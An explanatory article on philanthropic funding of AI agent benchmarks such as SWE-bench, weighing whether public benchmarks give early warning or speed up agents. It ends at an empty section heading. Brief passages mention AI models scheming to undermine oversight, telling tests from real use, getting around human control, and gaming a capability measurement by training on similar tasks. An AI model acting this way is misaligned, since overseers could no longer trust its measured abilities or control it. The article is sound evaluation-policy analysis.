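# Safety funders' support for AI agent benchmarks, and the charge that benchmarks speed up agents

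## What agent benchmarks are and why funding them is disputed

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an environment to perform them in and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use it to compare AI systems that act on their own over many steps. From 2023 on, safety funders (philanthropic bodies that give money to reduce severe risks from AI) paid researchers to build and publish agent benchmarks. The largest known programme is a request for proposals that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened in November 2023 and closed after awarding $25 million in grants. The funder wanted early warning of new capabilities, in time for someone to act. Critics objected that public benchmarks also give developers a target, and so may bring powerful agents sooner.

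### From chatbot to agent

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. A chatbot does little more than answer each message and wait for the next. An LLM agent connects the same kind of model to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, for example in a web browser or a terminal. The program returns the results to the model, which then selects the next action, and this cycle can run for hundreds of steps.

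Open Philanthropy used examples from programming and crime to show how agents differ from chatbots. A chatbot can draft a simple script, while a capable agent could also write tests for it, run them, search the web for the cause of a failure and try again. A chatbot can offer advice on stealing someone's identity, while an agent could carry out the theft. Agents could therefore be both more useful and more dangerous, "executing plans, rather than merely creating them", as Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, wrote in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023).

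### One task, from bug report to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a test of software repair, shows how the parts of a benchmark fit together. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where many programmers share code. Users there report faults as "issues", programmers offer fixes as "pull requests", and each project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass.

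One of these comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension formatted the keyword "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. In Jimenez and colleagues' worked example, the model received the issue text, some instructions and the full contents of the files that the human programmer had edited, 1,558 lines in all. It had to reply with a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

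A script then scored the patch without human judgement. It reset the Sphinx code to its state before the human fix, installed it, added the tests that came with that fix, applied the model's patch and ran the tests, which the model had no access to. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others, a median of 51 per task, pass on the old code and should still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass, with no partial credit.

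The model edited the right function, but its change made Sphinx behave as if the setting were always on. One test generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the correct text. That test failed, so the attempt scored zero.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored highest of the first models the researchers tried, at 1.96%, or about 45 tasks. Such first results are called the baseline for later systems to beat. To be eligible for Open Philanthropy's funding, a project had to deliver both a suite of tasks and the results of at least one baseline agent.

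In the 2023 baseline, the model gave one reply based on files that a search program or the researchers had picked out for it, so it was not working as an agent. An agent receives the issue and the whole codebase and has to find the faulty lines itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a typical setup in *SWE-bench Verified*, which covers a cleaned-up subset of 500 tasks. It places the agent in an isolated container with a command line and file-editing tools, blocks network access, and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human solution.

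The software around the model (prompts, tools, memory and the loop that connects them) is called the scaffold, and it substantially affects the result. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested key models, the same models scored significantly higher. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a low score may reflect a poor scaffold.

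### The same task as test, target and training material

A researcher who runs an agent on the Sphinx task and only records the result is using the task as a test. If the researcher then examines the failure, adjusts the scaffold, reruns the whole set of tasks and keeps whatever raised the score, the task has become a target. This practice is called hill-climbing. Shunyu Yao, a co-author of SWE-bench, uses the word without disapproval in *The Second Half* (2025), where he describes how a good general method can "hillclimb" many benchmarks.

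SWE-bench's own makers soon gave it this kind of attention. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) studied how the interface between a model and a computer affects performance, and built one suited to models, with its own tools for editing files, moving around a codebase and running tests. The resulting agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, far more than earlier systems that could not interact with the code. This research is useful for measuring what models can do, since a bad interface hides their ability, but it also produced a better agent that anyone can build on.

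With a training environment, the developer goes a step further and changes the model itself. The tests score every attempt without human labour, so a developer can let a model attempt many tasks and adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Alternatively, the developer can record good attempts and train a model to imitate them. Both methods need many tasks, which can be produced in bulk using SWE-bench's method of taking merged fixes and keeping their tests.

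Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training examples along with the benchmark, but these paired an issue with its human fix and did not have to include tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) added 2,438 tasks that a model can run. These follow the SWE-bench format but come from 11 other projects, to keep test tasks out of the training data. *SWE-smith* (2025) brought the number to 50,000 and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) to 100,000. In the 2026 paper, training a 30-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts nearly tripled its score on SWE-bench Verified, to 64%.

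### What a score is worth

Scores on a popular benchmark tend to rise until it saturates, meaning the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes the usual course as an S-curve. A model far too weak for the tasks scores near zero, a model of about the right ability moves up the slope, and a model far too strong scores at or near 100%.

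Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with scores still short of 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had produced the 500-task subset in 2024, asked engineers to examine 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. They found material faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the whole set, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Faulty tasks therefore accounted for a good part of the gap between the best score and 100%.

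OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Open Philanthropy explained it with the example of an interview about well-being. People may say they are satisfied with life because that is the respectable answer, and so score high even though their well-being is low. The problem applies across AI. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and what they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported science and misdirected policy.

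The Sphinx task can go wrong in this way too. Had the patch passed every test, the scoring script would have counted the bug as fixed, but Sphinx's maintainers might still have rejected it. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, studied this problem in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects, including Sphinx, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. Roughly half of those that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. But a score of 60% is no reason to expect an agent to resolve 60%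 of real issues unaided.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In one task from the project pylint, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. OpenAI found overly strict tests like this in 35.5% of the tasks it audited.

It also found contamination. Every leading model it probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks, because the tasks and their solutions are public and had ended up in the training data. Models that had trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, so scores can rise without any gain in skill. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that other developers do the same.

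### Why funders wanted such tests in 2023

When the safety funders began, their problem was that nobody seemed able to predict what language models would do next. In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compared forecasts with results. In mid-2021, superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had estimated scores for June 2022 on two difficult tests. They expected 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and the best model reached 68%. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and the result was 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, then scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the level of a human expert. Cotra added that many academics had privately told her they were surprised by its programming and reasoning.

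Experts also disagreed about what would follow. Some thought LLM agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought hype and narrow tests had greatly overstated the models' abilities, and expected a modest effect on a few sectors.

Open Philanthropy thought the existing tests could not settle this. Nearly all of them, including MMLU and MATH, measured how well a chatbot answers self-contained questions. The few that tested agents mostly used games, whose relevance to the real world is debatable, or small errands such as finding a fact on a website. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts who worried about catastrophe made the same predictions about MATH and MMLU as experts who did not, so scores on those tests could not help decide between them. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for tasks on which an agent's success would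 be hard to dismiss and its failure would be reassuring.

### The charge, the defence and three separate questions

Critics charge that such grants bring about what the funders fear. A demanding public benchmark helps developers see which changes to a model or scaffold work, and a rising score may reveal commercial uses and attract investment. If powerful AI arrives earlier as a result ("acceleration"), there is less time to make it safe. Cotra conceded much of this before the programme opened. In an email she reprinted in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she told senior people in the field that she expected the work to shorten the time to superhuman AI.

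Supporters of funding benchmarks argue that the world needs to know how capable agents are, and that this knowledge is worth some acceleration. Good benchmarks might reduce disagreement between sceptics and worried experts, give policymakers a sounder basis for safety rules, and provide warning if agents are about to become dangerous. They would also make it possible to require specified precautions from developers once tests show that their systems have certain capabilities. Open Philanthropy called the risk of acceleration real but judged that the benefits outweighed it.

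Three questions are mixed up in this dispute, and evidence on one of them does not answer the others.

Whether the funded benchmarks sped up agents depends on their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or the benchmark. Showing that agents improved on the benchmarks is not enough to establish this effect. Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy's request, and thank the National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle for support. Researchers were going to build at least some demanding agent benchmarks with money from other funders.

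Whether the benchmarks gave early warning depends on their validity and timing. Even an accurate test gives little warning if its scores rise only once the capability is already in use, and a test that saturates within months leaves little time to interpret its scores.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group with a very pessimistic view of AI risk, doubted that anyone could act on a warning from evaluations. Answering *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, he wrote that even if evaluations measured the right things, "there wouldn't really be anything to do about it". Companies do at least have rules that can use such measurements. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Scores alone cannot show whether a benchmark result has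 ever changed a developer's or a government's decisions.

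## What the funders asked for and what they paid for

Cotra announced the request for agent benchmarks on 10 November 2023, together with a smaller request for other research on the effects of LLMs. She and her colleagues published a long text on which abilities they wanted to foresee, what a good test would look like and which projects they would turn down. Readers can use public grant pages to compare those aims with most of the spending.

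### The 2023 request

Open Philanthropy wanted tests from which researchers could work out whether and when LLM agents would be able to do any of the following:

- replace or outperform humans in professions that account for a large share of the labour market;
- cause destruction on a large scale, for example by stealing billions of dollars, killing thousands of people or developing bioweapons;
- hugely accelerate research and development (R&D), especially on AI itself, by automating steps that used to hold it up.

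The funder's list included abilities that could directly cause large-scale destruction, tests for which are known as dangerous-capability evaluations. It also included the ability to replace accountants or programmers, which AI companies hope to sell. The funder was therefore bound to pay for some tests of abilities that developers already had commercial reasons to improve.

To work as advance warning, a benchmark needed what Open Philanthropy called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

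For construct validity, the funder preferred tasks that come up in a real profession or in committing a real crime, and wanted applicants to depart from the real setting as little as possible. It set a higher bar for benchmarks built on games, because sceptics and believers would draw different conclusions from the same score. In the slides for a public webinar on 29 November, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the presenter gave WebShop, a simulated shopping site, as a good example because its makers measured whether skill in the simulation carried over to reality.

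The hardest tasks also had to be consequential, so that success on them would impress even a sceptic. Open Philanthropy cited the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal for a new Turing test, in which an AI system has to make a million dollars. An agent that did this unaided, say by starting an online business, would clearly matter to the economy and pose serious risks. The bar for funding was lower. A benchmark should contain at least one task that would take a human expert, in a fairly common and well-paid job, a few hours or more. In its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic had similarly planned tasks of two to eight hours to test whether a model could accumulate resources and avoid being shut down.

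SWE-bench marks each task as pass or fail, so the score on a single task cannot rise gradually as agents improve. Open Philanthropy suggested partial credit, giving the example of a phishing experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 researched its volunteer target online and wrote a reasonable email, but produced an unconvincing web page. A pass-or-fail mark would hide how far the agent got. The funder said it was unsure how to make scores rise gradually in practice. Several LLM benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and it could not rule out the same for the new ones, which would then give little warning even if their tasks were realistic.

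Open Philanthropy was willing to give up convenience to get the three Cs. A benchmark could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per task to run, rely on human judges and give different results on repeated runs. It could contain only ten or twenty tasks, whereas WebArena, a test of everyday errands on websites, has 812. The funder justified these choices only on measurement grounds, but they also affect how useful a benchmark is to a developer. Twenty expensive tasks marked by experts would make a poor training environment. Partial credit, however, helps a developer by showing which of two failed attempts came closer.

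The clearest safeguard against acceleration was an Open Philanthropy eligibility rule that excluded projects whose main purpose was to design better agents and test them on existing benchmarks. The funder gave ReAct and Reflexion, two well-known agent designs, as examples of work it would reject. The safeguard was incomplete, and the funder acknowledged that some projects "may incidentally improve on LLM agent design" while establishing their baselines. Careful researchers have good reason to improve the design, since a poor scaffold lowers the score.

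Open Philanthropy also excluded tests of plain chatbots, tests of a model's values or fairness, and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It wanted to know how competently agents perform when they do not refuse. This kept the programme focused, but it also ruled out the benchmarks that would do the least harm if developers optimised for them. Optimising for a refusal test, for example, would produce a model that refused harmful requests more often.

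Open Philanthropy addressed the charge of acceleration in three sentences of its request. It wrote that there was a plausible argument that agent benchmarks might "inadvertently cause harm by accelerating extremely powerful and dangerous AI", but that it judged the benefits greater, and it referred readers to the survey of experts Cotra had made before the launch. In the webinar slides, under the heading "What about the capabilities externalities?", the presenter replied that in some cases researchers could reduce the risk by not releasing their benchmarks. The presenter added, as a personal view, that for most benchmarks the gains in consensus and governance outweighed the acceleration.

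Keeping a benchmark private is a real safeguard, but it works against one of the programme's aims. Sceptics who are supposed to change their minds because of a score will want to inspect the tasks. Neither the three Cs nor the list of optional properties mentions secrecy, and at least one grant was expressly for a public test. Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* describes support for a "publicly available benchmark" of agents' ability to make money on their own. (Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.)

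### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy expected to give $0.3 million to $3 million per project, including computing costs, over six months to two years. Academics, non-profits, company teams and individuals could apply. Open Philanthropy announced the closure of the request in July 2024.

The table lists 20 grants that the funder's published descriptions attribute to this request, grouped by subject. Most details come from the websites of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A few come from Longterm Wiki, an aggregator that copies grant records, in entries such as *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*.

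| Recipient (project leads) | What the benchmark was to test | Amount | Awarded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | Cyber: cybersecurity skills | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | Cyber: cyber operations | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | Cyber: cybersecurity skills | $1,721,079 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
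| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Cyber: hacking tasks | $800,000 | January 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Straumli (Paul Bricman) | Cyber: attack skills | $400,000 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | Cyber: hacking tasks | $265,000 | April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | AI research: speeding up AI R&D | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | AI research: generating project ideas | $880,000 | undated | Longterm Wiki |
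| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research: AI R&D | $863,143 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | AI research: academic machine learning | $756,396 | July 2024 | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| Matthew Kenney | AI research: speeding up AI R&D | $397,350 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
| ETH Zürich (Florian Tramèr) | AI research: attacks that beat published defences | $130,000 | September 2024 | Good Ventures |
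| FutureHouse | Other science: biology R&D | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science | Other science: judging, replicating and doing research | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | Professional work: software engineering | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Good Ventures |
| University of California, Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | Professional work: software engineering | $739,866 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
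| Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | Professional work: web-based tasks of engineers, managers and accountants | $547,452 | March 2024 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | Professional work: data science | $517,693 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Other: forecasting | $100,000 | undated | Open Philanthropy |
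| Harmony Intelligence | Other: making money autonomously | $54,270 | June 2024 | Good Ventures |
| **Total** | | **$19,930,969** | | |

These grants account for about 80% of the programme's $25 million, which leaves roughly $5 million untraced. Three of the awards date from after the July 2024 announcement, so they may not all be part of the $25 million.

Cyber benchmarks received $8.2 million (41% of the traced money), benchmarks of AI research $4.1 million (20%), and benchmarks of other science $4.6 million (23%). The four tests of professional work received $2.9 million (14%). Even if every untraced dollar went to tests of professional work, they would have received just under a third of the $25 million.

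Of the three capabilities the funder had set out to foresee, the one closest to what AI companies sell got the smallest share of the money. This helps the funder's case less than it may appear to, because a cheap benchmark can have far more influence than an expensive one. The categories also overlap, since programming skill helps with hacking and AI research. A critic could add that AI research is the worst ability to set as a target, because an AI system that improves AI would shorten the time to the other abilities.

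The largest traced grant also shows the limits of the rule against agent-building. FutureHouse received $2.9 million for biology benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy described it as a non-profit "with a mission to build semi-autonomous AIs that can conduct scientific research". The grant paid for tests, as the rule required. But an organisation that builds research agents is well placed to use such tests to improve its own, and the eligibility criteria did not prohibit this.

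Grant pages give each grant's purpose and amount, but not how much went on writing tasks and how much on building the agents to attempt them. They also do not show whether a recipient would have built the same benchmark with other money, or whether any developer used it to improve a product. They omit rejected applications, so an outsider cannot tell whether the tilt towards cyber reflects the funder's preferences or the proposals it received.

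### Conflicts of interest

Open Philanthropy disclosed one conflict of interest in a footnote. It had cited a set of METR tasks as an example of an eligible project, and it recommended METR's software tools and task format to applicants. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, Cotra's husband, founded and used to run. Christiano also commented on a draft of the request. No traced grant went to METR, so the conflict mainly concerns whose methods the funder promoted.

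In its acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy thanked Percy Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Florian Tramèr, among other outside researchers, for comments on its draft request, and all three went on to lead funded projects. Their grants come to $3.9 million, about a fifth of the traced money. Few academics could build agent benchmarks in 2023, and the request would probably have been worse without their advice. But the programme's advisers and recipients were a small group, and the people most inclined to doubt the value of benchmarks had little reason to be in it.

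### The companion request

Alongside the benchmark programme, Cotra's team opened a broader call for research on what LLMs were doing in the world. Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs* suggested methods including opinion polls, interviews with people who deploy agents, collections of real cases, expert forecasts and randomised trials, in which some people do a task with AI help and others without. In an existing trial, GitHub had found that programmers needed about one hour to write a simple web server with GitHub's AI assistant and two hours without it.

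The funder closed this call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. It had warned applicants that it was more likely to reject proposals under this call because their quality would vary more.

Open Philanthropy put more than twelve times as much money into benchmarks as into research such as polls and interview studies. The difference matters to the dispute because polls and interviews give developers no automatically scored task to optimise, and so carry less risk of speeding up agents. Open Philanthropy had a reason to want both kinds of research, since it was especially interested in forecasts of real-world effects that assumed a certain benchmark score, and such forecasts need benchmarks. Polls and trials also describe tools that people already use, so they are poorly suited to predicting abilities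 that do not exist yet.

### The narrower request of 2025

By early 2025 more people had a use for test results. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the previous year. Several governance proposals now relied on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated precaution, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a system is found to have a stated capability. These commitments depend on tests that can detect the capability, and the funder worried that existing tests were not good enough.

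In *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, Open Philanthropy invited applications until 1 April 2025 for grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It wanted harder benchmarks, research on interpreting and predicting test results, and ways to give outside evaluators secure access to companies' models.

The full text, now on the website of Coefficient Giving, is much more restrictive about benchmarks than its predecessor. Ability to replace human workers is no longer a subject of its own. The funder wanted tests of capabilities with a direct link to a global catastrophe:

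- automating the work of top AI researchers and engineers;
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar, hostile environments and winning in them;
- undermining human oversight, for example through persuasion or scheming;
- carrying out cyberattacks, ideally through every stage of an attack.

When it had a choice, Open Philanthropy preferred tests of a specific dangerous capability to tests of a general skill that might lead to one. It preferred tests of cyberattack to tests of programming, and of these it most preferred tests of the hardest steps in a cyberattack.

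Open Philanthropy also wanted tasks hard enough to resist saturation, probably ones that take world-class experts days. It had seen recent tests become less difficult for models. When FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard unpublished mathematics problems, came out, the leading models scored below 2%. OpenAI then reported 25% for its model o3, though OpenAI had access to the benchmark and used far more computing power on each attempt. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o3 scored 87.7%, while human experts scored 69.7%. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat humans in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that Open Philanthropy had funded under its 2023 request.

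An easy test can rule out a danger, because an agent that fails it is unlikely to manage anything worse. But once agents saturate the test, their scores no longer show whether they are dangerous. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for tests that could also rule a danger in, meaning a high score would be compelling evidence that an agent could cause serious harm.

Finally, the funder wanted researchers to hold back a representative part of their tasks as a private test set and measure the gap between scores on public and private tasks. A much higher score on the public tasks suggests contamination.

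Each of these changes makes a benchmark less useful to developers looking for a target. A company that sells office assistants gains little from a score on the hardest steps of a cyberattack, and it cannot tune a system to tasks it has never seen. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". Critics have the same worry, although the funder's request appears as a sub-point in a list about how to disclose results.

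The funder justified private test sets as a way to prevent contamination, and the focus on specific capabilities as a way to improve construct validity. It did not present the narrowing as a concession or suggest that the 2023 benchmarks had sped up agents. It counted government testers' use of two of those benchmarks as progress.

Open Philanthropy also kept AI research, the subject critics have most reason to fear, on the list. It noted in a footnote that developers have strong economic incentives to improve their models at AI research. In this area, dangerous capabilities can't usefully be separated from commercially valuable ones. The list of desirable extras also includes fine-grained grading and tasks that give an agent feedback from automatic graders. These features improve measurement, but a developer would also want them in a training environment.

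In one respect the 2025 request was further from the critics' position than the 2023 one. In 2023 Open Philanthropy excluded work on better agent designs. In 2025 it wanted research on how far prompts, scaffolds and extra training can raise a model's score, and it was interested in planning for bounties for people who beat the scores that companies report. It reasoned, soundly, that a safety test should reveal the most a model can do. One study it cited found that extra training improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points. An evaluator who skipped that step could declare a dangerous model harmless. But people who compete to raise a score are hill-climbing, whatever their motives, and if they publish their methods, others can use them to build stronger agents.

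A reader who commented on the Open Philanthropy announcement made a different objection, calling companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and arguing that tests such as Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, supported no conclusion relevant to any decision. The post's author replied that companies were not the main audience for the results and that voluntary frameworks should not settle such decisions in the long term. The author thought existing tests gave some evidence about the likelihood of catastrophe but had to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them. This modest defence makes the case for the new programme depend on governments and others using the results.

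At least two grants followed, and they fit the new emphasis. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a three-year grant of $3,390,000, awarded in June 2025, for Dawn Song to lead work on a benchmark of complete cyberattacks. That grant is larger than any traced grant under the 2023 request. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* records $1,922,145 for Hashimoto to develop capability measurements that depend less on factors such as style. His project concerns the quality of measurement in general, so the portfolio still included work on general skill.

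The funder has since listed evaluations as one topic among many. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, a Coefficient Giving request on AI governance covers six subject areas. One of them, technical governance, includes model evaluations, controls on computing power and the development of standards. The directory lists the request as possibly closed to applications.

### Who else pays

Other philanthropies have supported related work. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) lists questions about how far test results generalise: whether findings from small or openly available models hold for the largest ones, whether scaling laws allow confident predictions about safety, and what happens when several agents interact. Answers would make existing benchmarks more informative without adding new targets. The AI Safety Fund, run by the non-profit Meridian Institute, had a programme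 on agent evaluation and synthetic content. It offered up to $500,000 per award, according to DevelopmentAid's *RFPs* (2025), which is a sixth of the maximum in Open Philanthropy's 2023 request.

Governments have also paid for benchmarks, as the US National Science Foundation did for SWE-bench. Open Philanthropy listed a closed call by the UK's AI Safety Institute for both "Evaluations and Agent Scaffolding" as a model for applicants to study, so the British government was openly seeking better agents as well as tests for them. The institute also developed Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which Open Philanthropy encouraged its applicants to use. On a smaller scale, METR ran a bounty programme for people who contributed tasks.

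AI developers have the most obvious interest in benchmarks. In 2024 Meta invited outside researchers to apply for its *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant*, which lasted one year and did not require them to use Meta's Llama models. Developers also make benchmarks themselves, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

So many funders paid for benchmarks that developers would have had targets without the safety funders, especially in programming. Safety funders' money probably made more difference where there was less commercial reward for a public test, as with cyberattacks, or where the work was slow and expensive, as with tasks that take an expert days. In those areas, their grants could also do the most to get a test built early, along with any warning it gave about agents' abilities and any speedup it caused in their development.

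## The arguments, premise by premise

Both sides of the dispute rely on premises about how people respond to benchmarks. Publishing a benchmark speeds up agents only if developers, investors or researchers act differently because of it, and it makes people safer only if somebody with power over AI does.

### Five routes from a benchmark to faster agents

Developers can use a benchmark as a target, repeatedly adjusting their systems to raise the score. Safety researchers rely on the same process to make progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". If so, benchmarks of agents' skill should also spur work on making agents more skilled. The effect is weaker if developers already have good private tests of the same ability.

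A developer can also train a model on the tasks or similar ones. Keeping the tasks secret is only a partial defence, because a description may be enough to find or build similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) makes this point about METR's best-known result, a graph of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Most of the tasks behind the graph come from a suite called HCAST, and METR has published a description of each. The essay counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could train on similar contests to lengthen its model's measured horizon. The essay does not claim that any company has done this for METR's graph. Such training might also raise the score more than the underlying ability, which would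 make the measurement misleading without speeding up agents much.

Published scores can encourage companies to compete. One reader raised this fear in reply to Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), a defence of publishing test results. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models, so that no company could boast about its own results. ARC Evals, the team that became METR, replied that it had published only the number of agents that completed each task. METR's later graph names individual models, though it has no leaderboard and does not colour the models by company. Publishers can evidently weaken the incentive to compete while still telling outsiders how capable the best agents are.

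Evidence that agents are capable may attract investment. In January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and called agents' performance the exponential curve to bet on. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who had made a task for METR, takes this as a sign that METR's graph of the trend has probably brought more venture funding into AI. *How to game the METR plot* suggests the same, based on anecdotes. Neither essay traces any particular investment to the graph, and investors could also look at sales.

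Finally, part of a benchmark grant may pay students to learn how to build the baseline agent, and they may take that skill to a company. This could happen even if no developer ever looked at the benchmark. But the grant may also occupy people who would otherwise have spent those years building agents, so it is unclear whether funding these people speeds development up or slows it down.

### Three routes to greater safety

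Better tests might produce shared forecasts among researchers who, in the words of Open Philanthropy's request, are "starting from very different places" (*Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*). Shared forecasts are useful only if they are accurate, which depends on whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity). A benchmark that overstates agents' abilities could lead researchers to agree on a wrong forecast.

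Test results can also trigger precautions, most formally through if-then commitments. Christiano pointed out that results matter even without a formal commitment. For example, how well a company should guard a model against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. A company that underestimates its model may also wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use, or cannot get around human control.

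The remaining hope was to persuade doubters outside the field. Christiano expected information about capabilities to be an extremely important influence on policy, unless a dramatic accident came first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. For that to help, policymakers would have to act usefully on what they learned, and Soares doubted they could.

### Capabilities externalities

Safety researchers were arguing about such side effects before the benchmark programme began. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked readers to picture a chart with a safety metric on one axis and general capabilities on the other. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and "sequential decision making abilities in typical environments". The last of these is close to a definition of what agent benchmarks test.

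One method turns model A into model B, which is safer but no more capable. Another turns model A into model C, which is safer and more capable. Model C's extra capability is a "capabilities externality". Greater capability can help a model avoid mistakes or do damage, so a researcher who produces model C cannot claim to have reduced the total risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommended measuring how every safety method affects both the safety metric and indicators of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet or reward in Atari games. They advised researchers to try to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and the most cautious to look for methods that barely affect capability. Their example was anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice unusual inputs. Scores on it tend to rise with a model's general accuracy, but some methods improve it separately.

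A benchmark fits this scheme awkwardly because it measures models without changing them. But a developer who raises a score on a general agent benchmark has made a model more capable without making it safer. By this principle, a funder should prefer tests on which a higher score means a safer model, and should pay for tests of general skill only when the value of the information outweighs the harm of speeding up agents. The exclusion of refusal tests from the 2023 request conflicted with this principle. The funder, Open Philanthropy, knew the people behind the principle, since Hendrycks held one of its fellowships when he wrote the paper.

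Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipated the reply that safety researchers must sometimes advance capabilities to study future dangers. They answered that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers could wait to study new capabilities until others produce them. They wrote that advancing general capabilities "is obviously not neglected". This point also supports the defenders of benchmarks, because if the field is already crowded, a small contribution from safety researchers probably does little to change when powerful AI arrives.

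Some later defenders of testing say the risk depends on the subject tested. In one online exchange, a defender argued that AI developers don't want their models to be better at bioterrorism or cybercrime, so they are unlikely to optimise for tests of those abilities, while tests of automated AI research are riskier. A critic replied that less scrupulous companies might optimise for harmful abilities anyway, and that even scrupulous ones would optimise for general biology and chemistry tasks. Cyber skill is also a doubtful example, because finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it.

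*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* instead distinguishes tests of general ability from tests of how easily humans can monitor a model. It praises METR's monitoring tests because a company that competes on them makes its models easier to monitor. It asks organisations such as METR to shift effort towards these tests and away from measuring general ability. This is close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's principle applied to benchmarks, although monitoring tests would not give the early warning that the funder wanted.

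### Christiano's case for sharing

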